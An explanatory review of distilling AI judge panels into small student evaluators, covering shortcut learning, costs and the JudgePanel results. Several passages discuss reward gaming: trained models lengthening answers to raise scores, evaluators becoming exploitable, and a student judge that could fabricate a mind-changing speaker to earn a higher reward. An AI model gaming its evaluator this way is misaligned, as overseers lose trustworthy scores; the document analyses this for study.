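# Shortcut learning in evaluators distilled from expensive judgment processes

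## Replacing an expensive panel of AI judges with a cheap model

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to know how good their models' answers are, but the models produce far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore often have one language model grade another's answers, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. A more careful version, which costs more, uses a panel of several models. Each model assesses the answers, the models discuss their disagreements, and a vote or a final judge decides the result. Distillation trains one small model, the student, to reproduce the output of the panel, the teacher. It aims to keep most of the panel's quality at a fraction of the price. The teacher's final output, either a score or a choice between two answers, is its verdict, and the written record of how it reached the verdict is its trace.

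A student can predict a panel's verdicts well without judging answers the way the panel does. If the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer, more polished or more confident, a student that relies on any of these traits will usually be right and will score well on an ordinary test.

### One evaluation, step by step

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how long 20 shirts would take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Answers A and B both give 16 hours, using slightly different arithmetic. Both are wrong because the shirts dry side by side, so 20 still take four hours.

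Three models first read the question and the two answers independently. The first prefers B because it is clearer, with a confidence score of 5. The second notices that drying happens in parallel, finds both answers wrong and calls a tie, with confidence 4. The third also calls a tie, with confidence 5, but reasons that both answers are equally good if drying time grows in proportion to the number of shirts. Because the models disagree, they begin a discussion in which each can read the others' assessments. The first accepts the point about parallel drying and lowers its confidence to 4, but still prefers B. The second doesn't change its view, and the third now agrees with it. The panel is still split, so a final judge reads the whole history and rules a tie because both answers contain the same error and the difference in style is too small to matter.

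In the opening round, two of the three models returned a tie, one because it had solved the problem and the other because it had missed the mistake. Someone who collected only the verdicts could not tell these two ties apart.

The procedure comes from *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team. *CollabEval* drew its evaluators from four models (Mistral Large, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), shuffled the speaking order and allowed at most three rounds of discussion. The panel stops as soon as everyone agrees. If no verdict changes during a round, or the panel reaches the limit without agreeing, a stronger model decides. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with expert scores, the panel averaged between 2.07 and 2.34 rounds, depending on which aspect of the summary it was scoring.

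Other panels divide the labour differently. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several. In DEBATE, one model proposes a score and another attacks it. CourtEval adds a defender, and the original grader revises its score after both sides have argued. Some judges also have tools, so they can go through a coding agent's work log and check, for instance, whether the code compiled at intermediate stages. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that judges long mathematical solutions. Each juror lists the defective steps with evidence and a severity rating. A moderator, which sees only the jurors' conversation and not the problem or the solution, picks the next speaker. It closes the discussion when everyone agrees, when a full round brings no new argument or when the jurors start repeating themselves.

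### What a panel costs, and why people want a copy

Discussion among judges uses many tokens (words or fragments of words). Wang and colleagues measured the usage of a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The jury made 2,173 model calls and used 31.9 million tokens, or roughly 160,000 per solution. A single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, made 200 calls and used 4.2 million tokens.

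In dollars, though, the jury was cheaper. It cost $12.35 and the single Opus pass cost $79.13, because the open model is so much cheaper per token. Whether a panel is expensive therefore depends on what it is compared with. A panel of cheap models can cost less than one frontier judge, but it still makes about eleven calls where any one of its members would make one. At the jury's price, judging a million solutions would cost about $62,000 and take nearly eleven million calls, not counting the waiting time.

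Volumes of that order are plausible. Wang and colleagues name three uses for such a judge: filtering training data, supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and diagnosing a model's errors on benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator has to score every answer the model writes during training, because the training process uses those scores to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds reranking of candidate answers and, increasingly, control of AI agents while they work. Wang and colleagues also point out that the terms of use of closed frontier models generally rule them out as judges in reinforcement learning.

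The distilled student in Qian and colleagues' *JudgePanel* has 14 billion parameters, while the panel they used as a benchmark has 260 billion in total. The reduction in time is smaller, from 2.9 minutes per 100 items to 1.5, because this particular student writes out a whole discussion before it decides.

The panel itself may not be worth copying. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of three agents built on the same model on six benchmarks for fact-checking and detecting invented claims. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single-agent reference to 4.4 points below it. It was reliably better on two benchmarks and reliably worse on one, and the other three results were inconclusive. The reference used a different variant of the model, so these figures do not isolate the effect of debate. Still, the agents' errors were strongly correlated, and Ji's explanation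 is that agents which share a model and the same evidence can shift their threshold for a verdict without learning anything new.

Wang and colleagues got a better result from a similar design. Their three copies of gpt-oss-120b beat the best single copy by 13 points on a measure that balances catching bad steps against not flagging good ones. Most of that kind of gain seems to come from pooling independent readings. Combining every defect listed by any juror did better than deliberation in two of the six panels they tested.

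Agreement, the share of items on which the student's verdict matches the panel's, measures how closely the student copies the panel. It does not measure whether the verdicts are correct, because a perfect copy would also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

### Three kinds of student

The simplest student outputs a number and nothing else. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the standard construction. The network turns a question x and an answer y into a long list of numbers h(x, y), its internal representation, and a final layer with weights u combines them into one score:

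r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Training uses pairs in which the teacher preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻, and minimises the average of

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other's. The teacher's reasons appear nowhere in the formula. A student that learns from verdicts in this way, without traces, is a label-only student.

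Another kind of student writes a rationale, a few sentences of reasons, before giving its verdict. Because a language model produces text from left to right, the reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first.

The most elaborate kind of student simulates a whole panel. The student in *JudgePanel* writes one continuous text containing three speakers' assessments, their disagreement, their revised positions and a final ruling. Because one model writes all three speakers, their opinions are not independent in the way that the opinions of two different models reading the same answer are. Trace-trained students are those that learn to write out the teacher's reasoning, at any length, before giving a verdict.

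### From amplification to distilled judges

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a fast model to imitate a slow, composite system on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. A human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, several copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the results. The model then trains to predict the combined answer in one step. As the model improves, the expert and the copies of the model produce better combined answers, and the model then trains on those.

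The experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. On these tasks, the method learned almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

The decomposition is used only during training, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the trained model "might end up solving the task in a totally different way". They counted this as an advantage, since working through a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than solving it whole. That seems right when a student model reaches sound verdicts by a quicker method than its panel, but it becomes a problem if the method works only on the kind of item the student trained on.

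Judges distilled from chatbots followed in 2023. PandaLM was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) then used verdicts from the more capable GPT-4. They gathered 105,000 tasks, collected answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score random pairs of answers and explain the scores. For about $4,000 they obtained 100,000 training judgments, which they used to fine-tune (train further) existing models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The largest agreed with GPT-4 on 90% of the validation pairs. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics processors.

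It reached that speed by giving its scores first and leaving out the reasons. With reasons, the same job took 50 minutes. Zhu and colleagues tried putting the explanation first in a small-scale version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and agreement with GPT-4 hardly changed (75.5% against 75.9%). The same small-scale model changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs when the two answers were swapped, although their order has nothing to do with their quality. GPT-4 did so on about 14%. The headline figure of 90% comes from validation pairs built from the same pool of tasks and the same 11 models as the training pairs.

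Developers still fine-tune judges on synthetic judgments, but many now add reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for reaching a correct verdict and leaves it some freedom in how to get there. The source of the synthetic data has also begun to change. According to Qian and colleagues, earlier trained judges drew theirs from a single model, and their own is the first compact judge to learn from a panel's deliberations. Their paper dates from August 2026, so most of what is known about distilled judges comes from those trained on one strong model's judgments, or from evaluators trained on human preferences or correct answers. How far these findings apply to judges trained on a panel's deliberations is partly a guess.

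### Shortcuts, and the question they raise

The standard account of shortcut learning comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

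They also built a toy example that shows why ordinary testing misses this. A small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images perfectly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but could only guess once the shapes moved around. A test on familiar data can't show which rule the network learned, because all three give the same answers. Only a distribution shift, a difference between the items a model trained on and the items it is later given, can distinguish them.

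For an evaluator, the equivalent of the grass is a surface cue. This is a feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, that a model can detect without checking whether the answer is good. A shortcut is a rule that predicts verdicts from surface cues and fails on answers whose cues don't match their quality.

Suppose a panel always picks the better of two answers, and in 90% of the training pairs the better answer is also the longer one. One student model always picks the longer answer. Another checks the content but errs at random on 10% of pairs. Both agree with the panel on 90% of familiar pairs. On pairs where the better answer is shorter, the student that checks content still agrees 90% of the time, while the one that picks by length never does. The central question about any distilled judge is therefore which changes to an answer would change its verdict, and two students that agree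 with the panel equally often on familiar pairs can differ completely in this respect.

Something close to this happens in real evaluators. Razin and colleagues compared two score-only designs that can share the same training data, loss and underlying language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The first is the construction described above, which computes the score from the model's internal representation. The second computes it from the probability the model assigns to the exact words of the answer. Razin and colleagues trained both designs on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, starting from each of six language models. They then tested both on familiar kinds of answers that they had paraphrased or translated, changing the wording but not the meaning. The first design held up better. The second depends more on the particular words, so training that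 raises its score for one answer may leave its score for a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. The match with the invented case is only partial, because the second design often did worse on familiar data as well.

Neither design learned from a panel, so this is evidence about evaluators in general. The word-based design did as well as the other or better when Razin and colleagues changed the subject matter instead of the wording, by training on general instructions and testing on mathematics and code. A student model can handle one kind of shift and fail on another, so a single test on unfamiliar data can't show that it is robust to both.

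People who deploy a student model also can't assume that the items it judges will stay similar to its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that during reinforcement learning, the model being trained gradually produces answers unlike those its evaluator learned from, and the evaluator's scores can then become less reliable or easier to exploit.

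## Why a student can match verdicts without the reasoning

A label-only student's loss depends only on its scores, so two students that give every training pair the same scores have the same loss, even if one found the arithmetic mistake that decided the panel's vote and the other counted words.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, formalize this for evaluators that learn from human preferences. They divide the features a model can extract from an answer into those that reflect the qualities people want and spurious ones such as length, tone or flattery. When the spurious features correlate with preference in the training data, a model can reduce its loss by basing its scores on them. The argument doesn't depend on who supplied the labels, so it also applies to a panel's verdicts.

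A student is likely to use an available shortcut because the student can't repeat some of the teacher's checks, and because gradient training, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its loss, tends to pick up simple features before complicated ones.

### Checks that the student cannot repeat

Wang and colleagues' jury could discuss each solution at length, and some judges can run the code they are judging. A score-only student must produce its score in a single pass through its network, with no tools and no way to write down intermediate results.

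Much of the evidence on what a single pass can't do concerns Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that chooses from given options in about 0.2 seconds without writing any text. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on logs in which people join and leave projects. Jev could always report what happened to one person on one day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. When it was asked which projects that person belonged to at the end, it began to fail once the answer depended on two updates, and with sixteen updates it was right only 53–80% of the time. It answered every question correctly after the experimenters removed the other people's entries, so the errors came from having to combine several records while keeping them apart from similar ones, not from the number of updates alone.

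Yang and colleagues then added a one-line summary of the person's current projects. When the summary was correct, Jev was always right. When it left out the latest update, Jev repeated the outdated answer in 68% of cases with short logs and 93% with the longest, even though the log contradicted it. The summary works much like a surface cue, because it is easy to read and Jev relied on it more as the log became longer and harder to check.

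The same limit appeared on 738 ordinary decision questions, which Yang and colleagues graded by how many tokens of reasoning another model needed to solve them. Jev's accuracy fell from 99% on questions that needed fewer than 250 tokens to 50% on those that needed more than 4,000. Starting from a model that had learned to reason didn't help. They trained Kev, one of Jev's open imitators, from two versions of the same base model, one of which normally thinks before answering, and the two versions did equally well on these questions. The model seems to use what it learned about reasoning only when it writes.

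*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 one-pass models with judges that generate text. One of the one-pass models, Kev, has a version with 4 billion parameters. Comparing it with a reasoning model of the same size and family separates the effect of reasoning from that of size. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with one correct answer each, this version of Kev scored 68% when it answered a checklist of short questions about each answer. The other model scored 84% when it reasoned first, but took a median of 117 seconds per judgment, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev.

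Subramanian also gave the one-pass judges a reference answer written by a larger model, so they only had to check each answer against it. Eleven of the 14 then scored 90–93%, not statistically different from the best reasoning judge's 95%. These judges could compare two results but often couldn't work out the right one themselves. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found the same divide without reference answers. Jev came within three points of the much larger GPT-6 where the verdict was clear from the text, but trailed it by 7 to 28 points in mathematics, code, logic and expert knowledge, where a judge has to work out the verdict.

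None of these judges is known to have learned from a panel, and TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's training data. They show what a one-pass student could do, regardless of its teacher. The gap also depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested ordinary language-model judges that were told to give verdicts without reasons. On hard comparisons, the consistency of a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, worsened by 52%, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

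A student trained on reasoning traces can do more computation before its verdict, because it can write down intermediate steps. But imitating written steps doesn't teach it every procedure. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, wrote programs that solve nine kinds of puzzle, turned their steps into prose and trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the result. Where each step follows from the one before, as in unit conversion, the model learned the procedure almost perfectly. But for puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits, the program has to try possibilities and backtrack. It solved 71% of these, while the model solved at most 7%.

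The model's arithmetic was correct on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions to keep or drop a possibility were correct only 16–57% of the time. In one case it needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. When Patel revealed which symbol stood for which digit, so that the model could work forwards, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Patel's teacher was a program and the task was solving puzzles, so applying the result to judging is an analogy. But a panel member that tries several readings of a proof before finding the flaw is also searching, and a student could learn to write text that looks like that search without learning to search.

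### What the student does with the rest

Suppose a student can detect the decisive flaw in half of all pairs. In the other half it can't, perhaps because the panel found the flaw by running code, but the longer answer wins 80% of the time. If the student picks the longer answer whenever it finds no flaw, it agrees with the panel on

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%

of pairs. If it guesses instead, it agrees on 75%.

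Now suppose length no longer predicts the winner in new pairs. The student that uses length drops to 75%, the same as the student that guesses. If the correlation reverses, so that the longer answer wins only 20% of the time in the half the student can't check, the student that uses length drops to 60%, while the one that guesses stays at 75%.

Using length reduces the student's loss on the training data. In the half that the student can't check, the loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a probability of 80%, which means scoring it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher. This gives an average loss of 0.50 on those pairs, compared with 0.69 for even odds. No other use of what the student can detect does better, so more thorough training would not remove the shortcut, and another million pairs of the same kind would only make the student's estimate of the 80% more precise.

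The damage depends on how many pairs the student can't check. If it could detect the flaw in 80% of pairs, using length for the rest would give 96% agreement, and a full reversal would reduce this to 84%, a loss of 12 points instead of 30.

### When more data helps

More data can remove a shortcut if the student is able to learn something better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule p on N examples is

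L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. With few examples, a short and inaccurate rule is cheapest. A longer and more accurate rule takes over once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

In the worked example, relying on length uses about 0.36 more bits per pair than checking every answer would. If describing the check took an extra 36,000 bits (an invented figure), the student would switch to it after about 100,000 pairs. But a student that can't carry out the check has no better rule to switch to, however many pairs it trains on.

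Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to tell low digits from high ones and the digit's colour also predicted the answer. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, at about the point the theory predicted. They then added small watermarks, which were more predictive than shape but harder to learn because there were many of them. The use of shape now peaked at a medium amount of data and declined as the networks learned the watermarks. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

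More data can therefore replace a simple shortcut with a complicated one. For a distilled judge, the equivalent of the watermarks might be the writing habits of the models that produced the training answers. *JudgeLM*'s training answers came from only 11 models, and with enough pairs a student could learn to recognise each model and remember which ones usually win. This is speculation, since Marty and colleagues worked only with small images and features that don't overlap.

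### Simple features come first

A student may also take the shortcut on pairs it could have learned to check. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in one small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone predicts the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

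The network has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh batches of examples. The shortcut grows exponentially from early on, because a single number gives the network a consistent direction to move. XOR starts much more slowly. Once the shortcut is strong, the network gets most examples right, and those examples barely change its weights. The network could still learn XOR from the exceptions, but there are too few of them. By the theorem, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions, after training that would have been enough to learn XOR if the shortcut had been absent.

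The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as d grows, with λ far below 1/log d. A fixed 20% of exceptions, as in the worked example, falls outside it. For that case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of a single unit of the network, in which the shortcut settles at a score of ln((1 − λ)/λ) and XOR then grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

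until it overtakes. With 20% exceptions the rate is 0.44, and with 1% it is 0.09, so learning the real rule takes roughly five times as long. In the simulations with more exceptions, the network did eventually learn XOR, but it kept the shortcut too, in a separate group of units.

The less reliable a spurious cue is, the stronger it has to be for a student to learn it first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the condition βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ for a spurious feature to grow faster than the real one early in training. Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and real features in the input, and α is how often the spurious feature matches the label. If it matches 80% of the time, it has to be about 1.7 times as strong as the real feature. Length probably meets this condition easily when the real feature is a subtle error in a proof.

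The training method matters as well. Most developers train language models with Adam or a relative of it rather than SGD. These methods adjust the step size separately for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks on digits with a coloured patch in the corner and then swapped the colours. The networks trained with Adam relied more on the digits and less on the patch than those trained with SGD. But SGD's preference for simple features isn't always a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns several features at once. SGD did better when the misleading pixel was faint, which left the real feature dominant, and worse when the pixel was bright.

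All of this work uses small networks trained from scratch, whereas a distilled judge starts from a pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the complicated rule easier to learn, so the theory probably overstates the problem for a capable student.

Where the bias does operate, it may barely affect the score on an ordinary test. Suppose the student in the worked example could have learned to find flaws in half of the pairs but learned to in only 30%, and that length predicts the verdict equally well in the rest. Its agreement falls only from 90% to 86% on familiar data, but from 60% to 44% after a reversal.

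### When another route is good enough

Using a cue is sometimes right. If someone asks for a packing list for two weeks of camping, an answer with three items is worse because it is short. In the worked example, a student that ignores length loses 15 points of agreement for as long as the correlation lasts. Even if the longer answer won only 60% of the uncheckable pairs on new data, using length would still give 80% agreement, compared with 75% for guessing. Using length lowers agreement only when it predicts the wrong answer more often than the right one.

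Whether a cue such as answer length keeps working on new data depends on why it worked in training. If longer answers won because they covered more of the question, length should remain useful on new topics where completeness matters. If they won because the best models in the training set happened to be wordy, length stops being useful when other models write the answers. It also becomes unreliable when a model learns to lengthen its answers to raise its score. A judging panel that itself favours length is a separate problem.

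A student also has to let any flaw it can detect override a cue. The student in the worked example does this by using length only when it has found nothing else, but real evaluators may not. In Subramanian's tests, Jev lost 13 points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and the other one-pass judges lost 15 to 33. GPT-5.6, a large general model, lost 11 points when it answered without reasoning, so this weakness isn't confined to small judges.

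A student can also reach good verdicts by a quicker method that doesn't rely on surface cues. Christiano and colleagues expected this of their amplified models, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, answer questions using slow, multi-step procedures, then trained the same model to give the final answers without the steps. On one task, joining the last letters of two words, the original model was right 30% of the time when answering directly and 44.5% with the slow procedure. The student reached 98%, helped by a filter that kept only answers on which repeated runs of the procedure agreed.

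Another of their tests used trivia questions, some of which came with a misleading cue, an opinion that could bias the answer. The slow procedure first rewrote these questions to remove the opinion. The original model answered 52% of them correctly, the procedure 76% and the student 81%, although the student never rewrote anything. This is probably because the procedure's answers didn't follow the opinions, so following them no longer reduced the student's loss. Training on verdicts alone can weaken a shortcut if the training data contain enough cases where the cue is wrong.

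Yu and colleagues also succeeded with a judge whose slow version breaks an evaluation into separate criteria and merges the results. They failed with complex mathematics, which fits the divide between verdicts that a model can read off the text and verdicts it has to derive. When the verdict can be read off the text, a one-pass judge can compete with much larger models. Five of Subramanian's 14 such judges were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 run without reasoning on all five benchmarks that involved picking the best of several answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made 27 comparisons between Jev and language-model judges. Jev was clearly better in four, clearly worse in four and on par in eight, and the other 11 were inconclusive. All four losses were on graded scales. On one of them, the helpfulness ratings in a dataset called HelpSteer2, a rule that always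 gave the same rating beat every version of Jev, so a match between ratings can prove very little.

A student that can't make some of the panel's checks is still useful if it can signal which ones. In the worked example it is certain about the half it can check and only 80% confident about the rest, so its developers could send every case below 90% confidence to the panel. This would work even after the correlation reversed, because the reversal doesn't change the student's confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* did something similar with Jev and GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy at 41% of its cost.

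The method works worst when the shortcut is strong. If the longer answer had won 99% of the uncheckable training pairs, the student would be 99% confident about them and would pass almost none to the panel. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in Jev. Its confidence predicted its mistakes well when it was combining records, but when an outdated summary had misled it, its confidence was almost no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

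## Choosing what the student is trained on: verdicts, explanations or the full discussion

A panel produces much more than a verdict, and developers have to decide how much of its output to train the student on.

Verdicts alone require the fewest model calls. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one, already supplies human verdicts on many pairs, so labeling those pairs requires no calls. The finished student can also answer in a single pass. One explanation per pair takes one call and gives the student something to write before its verdict. Independent assessments from three models take three calls, and some of their errors cancel out. A full discussion under *CollabEval*'s rules takes three calls if three speakers agree immediately, and thirteen if they use all three rounds and still need the final judge.

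One reason to train the student on the full discussion is that it preserves rejected arguments, which a single explanation would often leave out. In the shirt example, the trace records one model's preference for the clearer answer and the final judge's reason for overruling it. A student that learns to write both sides may learn to notice an attractive feature and then discount it.

Some evidence suggests that a panel's reasons contain useful information beyond its verdict. Wang and colleagues had a jury mark the faulty steps in 877 mathematical solutions, then asked the model that wrote the solutions to try again. The model got 71.2% of the retries right when it was given only the locations of the faulty steps, and 76.2% when it was also given what was wrong and how serious the fault was. The experiment tested repairing solutions, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on the jury's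 reasons.

### The JudgePanel comparison

Qian and colleagues compared all four kinds of training data in *JudgePanel*. They ran their panel on 20,000 human-labelled Chatbot Arena pairs and kept only the traces whose verdict matched the human label, about 8,500 (43%). That is a low agreement rate for a teacher, although a pair can also be a tie and people often disagree about which chatbot answer is better.

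They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, for about two hours on eight GPUs. The final student had another 22 hours of reinforcement learning, but the comparison of training data covers only the fine-tuning stage.

They tested the students on two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. RM-Bench has 3,981 items whose answers differ subtly in content. It comes closer to testing for shortcuts because it varies style separately from correctness. A student that always picks the more polished answer does no better than chance when right and wrong answers have the same mix of styles.

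| Training data | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-14B) | 86.24 | 72.25 |
| Labels only | 87.84 | 76.26 |
| Single explanation | 88.14 | 77.64 |
| Independent votes | 88.50 | 78.56 |
| Panel traces | 89.53 | 83.77 |

Training the student on panel traces instead of labels raises its score by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 7.5 on RM-Bench. RM-Bench's greater room for improvement doesn't account for the difference, because the traces also remove a larger share of the label-only student's errors there, 32% compared with 14% on RewardBench. Most of the RM-Bench gain, 5.2 points, comes from training on the full discussion instead of independent votes.

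Qian and colleagues report one figure per condition, without error bars. Based only on the number of test items, the RewardBench gain is about twice its standard error and could be partly due to chance. The RM-Bench gain is about eight times its standard error, which is too large to be explained by the random choice of test items, but a second training run might give a different figure.

The result supports the claim that panel traces teach the student something that labels don't, and that this matters most on a test where style can mislead. It is weaker evidence that the student relies less on style, because RM-Bench also tests whether a judge notices small errors. A student that became better at finding them would score higher even if it favored polished answers as much as before. Separating these two explanations would require scores broken down by whether the wrong answer was the more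 polished one, and Qian and colleagues report only the overall score.

The label-only student scored four points higher on RM-Bench than the original model. This also doesn't fit the simplest explanation of shortcuts, because if training on labels had mainly taught the student to prefer polished answers, its score should have fallen.

A developer who looked only at RewardBench might reasonably have concluded that training on explanations wasn't worth the effort. *JudgeLM*'s results on familiar pairs suggested the same.

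### Is it just the extra writing?

Unlike the label-only student, the student trained on panel traces writes at length before its verdict, so some of the gain might come from the extra computation, regardless of what the text contains.

The comparison offers some evidence that length is not all that matters. Training on independent votes, which include several assessments per pair, improved the RM-Bench score by only 0.9 points over training on a single explanation. If only length mattered, the gain should have been larger.

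Longer output doesn't reliably help untrained judges. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small open models as judges under two output limits, 10 tokens and 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-14B, the model that Qian and colleagues trained, was right 89.5% of the time with short verdicts and 87.9% with long ones. Of the thirteen models tested under both limits, eight were more accurate with short verdicts in mathematics, and eight were more accurate with long ones in general reasoning. One of the largest differences was on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, where Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% when it could write at length.

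These judges were given the reference answer, so in mathematics they mostly had to compare two results. *JudgePanel*'s student has no reference answer and probably benefits more from writing. A fair control would be a student trained on one model's explanations, each as long as a panel trace, but Qian and colleagues didn't include one.

Which model wrote the explanations may matter too. The example of a single explanation that Qian and colleagues give comes from a Qwen model, while the panel they use as a benchmark has 260 billion parameters in total. If a weaker model wrote all the single explanations, part of the gain from panel traces comes from having a stronger teacher.

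### What the human labels do

Qian and colleagues discarded every trace whose verdict differed from the human one. The verdicts in the panel-trace data are therefore the same as the human verdicts, and the student imitates the panel's reasoning only on cases where people agreed with its conclusion.

The discussion therefore can't have helped the student by giving it more accurate labels, so the benefit has to come from the text or from the choice of pairs. Pairs on which a panel and a person agree are probably clearer than average. This could explain part of the gap if the label-only student trained on all 20,000 pairs and the other on only the 8,500 clearer ones, but not if both trained on the same 8,500. The paper doesn't report which pairs each student trained on, or how many.

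The paper also doesn't report how often the student and panel agree. On RewardBench, the panel's accuracy is 94.5% and the student's is 91.3% after reinforcement learning. Because each item has two possible verdicts, the two could agree on anywhere from 86% to 97% of items, depending on how many mistakes they share. The paper gives no panel score for RM-Bench, so readers can't tell how many of the student's errors there come from the panel.

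Checking that a verdict is correct doesn't establish that the reasons given for it are correct. Qian and colleagues print one coding example in full to illustrate how discussion corrects mistakes. The task gives two numbers, and each operation subtracts the sum of the second number and a power of two from the first. The program has to find the fewest operations that reach zero, or report that reaching zero is impossible. After k operations, the powers of two must add up to at least k. Only program B checks this, so when both numbers are 4, program A returns one operation, although no number of operations works.

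One of the three speakers noticed the missing check immediately. A second also preferred B, but because it believed that Python's bin function turns negative numbers into text without any 1s, which would make A accept impossible cases. This is false, since bin(-5) gives "-0b101", and A rejects negative numbers anyway. The third speaker initially preferred A for being cleaner, but during the discussion the second speaker's argument helped persuade the third to switch to B. The speaker who had found the real flaw also accepted the false argument and raised its confidence from 4 to 5.

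The panel reached the correct verdict unanimously and with full confidence. A filter that looks only at verdicts would keep this trace, and a student trained on it would learn to write a false statement about Python on the way to a correct answer. The example shows that a correct, unanimous verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, though one example can't show how common such traces are.

### Whether the student deliberates

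Qian and colleagues also ask whether their student "genuinely deliberates rather than mimicking format". Their main evidence is that when a simulated speaker changed its vote, the final verdict was correct 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench, which they compare with about 50% for random changes.

The student's accuracy when a speaker changes its vote should be compared with its overall accuracy, which is 91.3% on RewardBench and 87.5% on RM-Bench, rather than with 50%. By that comparison, its verdicts are about as accurate when a speaker changes its vote as they are in general. The measure also counts cases in which most speakers were right from the start, including some in which one speaker moved from the right answer to the wrong one without affecting the result. Pairs that cause disagreement are probably harder than average, so equal accuracy on them may be some evidence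 that the discussion helps. A more useful measure would be how often the discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one, minus how often it did the reverse.

The student also had a direct incentive to produce such changes. During reinforcement learning, one part of the reward gives a trace 1.0 if the opening round is unanimous and correct, or if a speaker changes its vote in the discussion and the final verdict is correct. Otherwise, a trace in which no one changes their vote gets 0.3, even if the verdict is correct. Once the student has written a disagreement, the trace therefore needs a change of vote to get 1.0. Since the student writes all the speakers, it could get the higher reward by giving one of them a mistaken opinion to abandon later.

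Removing this part of the reward lowered accuracy to 88.2% on RewardBench and 84.7% on RM-Bench. The RewardBench result was below the 89.5% reached without reinforcement learning. Because this part of the reward encourages both good discussion and correct verdicts, the experiment does not show that good discussion leads to good verdicts.

The rest of the evidence concerns wording. Only about 15% of the four-word sequences in the discussions had appeared in the opening assessments, and the speakers worded things differently from one another. A student that paraphrased its first opinion three times could produce similar figures.

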